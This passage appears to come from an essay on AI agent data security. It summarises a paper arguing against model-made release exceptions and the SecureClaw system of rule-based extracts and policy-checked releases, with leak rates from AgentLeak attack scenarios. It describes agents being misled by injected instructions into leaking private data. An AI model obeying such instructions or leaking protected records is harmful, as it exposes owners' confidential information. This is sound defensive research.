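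*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues against relying on a model to decide when to make an exception, even though a model can compare a summary with its sources in seconds. Nobody can write down exactly which requests a model will allow, so nobody can verify its decisions in advance, and the text it is checking may contain instructions designed to mislead it. The paper argues that a policy must authorise any exception, which must still be subject to checks while the agent runs.

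A model can safely do part of the work, such as suggesting a version of the summary without the sensitive paragraph or pointing out a sentence that the owner might miss. It could also refuse a release by itself, because a mistaken refusal only causes a delay, while a mistaken release can't be undone. An owner might reasonably let a model approve releases from low-risk documents, such as old meeting notes, but the owner should make that decision in advance and limit it to those documents.

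### Releasing a little by a fixed rule

Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, replace the individual decision with fixed rules. When an agent opens a protected record, their system, SecureClaw, keeps the original in a separate store. The model gets a reference number and a short extract, which in the case of an invoice might be "vendor A, amount $4.2k, due Friday". Ordinary code produces the extract without a language model:

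- It keeps at most eight fields or items from each list or group.
- It cuts each text field to 512 characters.
- It replaces email addresses, account numbers and web addresses with placeholders.
- It removes certain markers that often accompany hidden instructions.

Ma and Schmid treat the extract as a deliberate declassification, which a company can inspect and change. The extract gives the agent enough to plan with. To send the invoice itself, the agent submits a request that includes the recipient, and a policy engine approves or refuses it. A separate program confirms that the approval matches the request exactly before it retrieves and sends the original invoice, so an approval to send something to Carol can't be reused to send it to Bob. In one test, the program refused all 25 forged or altered requests and accepted all four valid ones.

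Using GPT-4o mini, the researchers also ran 496 attack scenarios from AgentLeak, a test of leaks in agents' answers, messages and memory. Private data leaked in 3.2% of them with SecureClaw and in 94.0% with no defence. Fifteen of the 16 leaks with SecureClaw were in the final answer.

To measure how much the extracts reveal, Ma and Schmid made 122 pairs of records that differed in one secret. If both records produced the same extract, the extract didn't reveal the secret. The extracts differed in 35 pairs, or 28.7%. The placeholders hid every change to an ordinary email address, account number or web address. But the extracts revealed the secret in all 12 pairs where it was in the first 512 characters of a text, and in every pair where it was in a short subject line or among the first eight items of a list.

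For such extracts, the researchers prove a limit on what an attacker who controls the agent can learn. Let Δᵢ measure how different the extracts from the *i*th record would be under two possible secrets, from 0 (identical) to 1 (always distinguishable). After *m* records:

attacker's advantage ≤ min(1, Δ₁ + … + Δₘ) + a tiny chance of guessing a reference number

An advantage of 0 means the attacker can't tell the two possibilities apart, and an advantage of 1 means the attacker may be able to tell them apart every time. A single revealing extract is enough to raise the limit to 1, where it no longer guarantees any protection.

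The rules therefore suit an invoice better than a memo. Important news often comes in the first paragraph, so a shortened extract may still contain the secret. If document B begins "Harlow is leaving in June", the extract will include that sentence. The amount and due date on an invoice can be sensitive too, but its owner can look at each field once and decide whether to release it.

SecureClaw uses these extracts to inform the agent, not to decide what Bob may read. A company could adapt the idea for readers by having each document's owner choose a few fields that more people may see. The owner of document B might let everyone see the date of its last update, and its title if that isn't revealing, but ask to approve any sentence drawn from the text.
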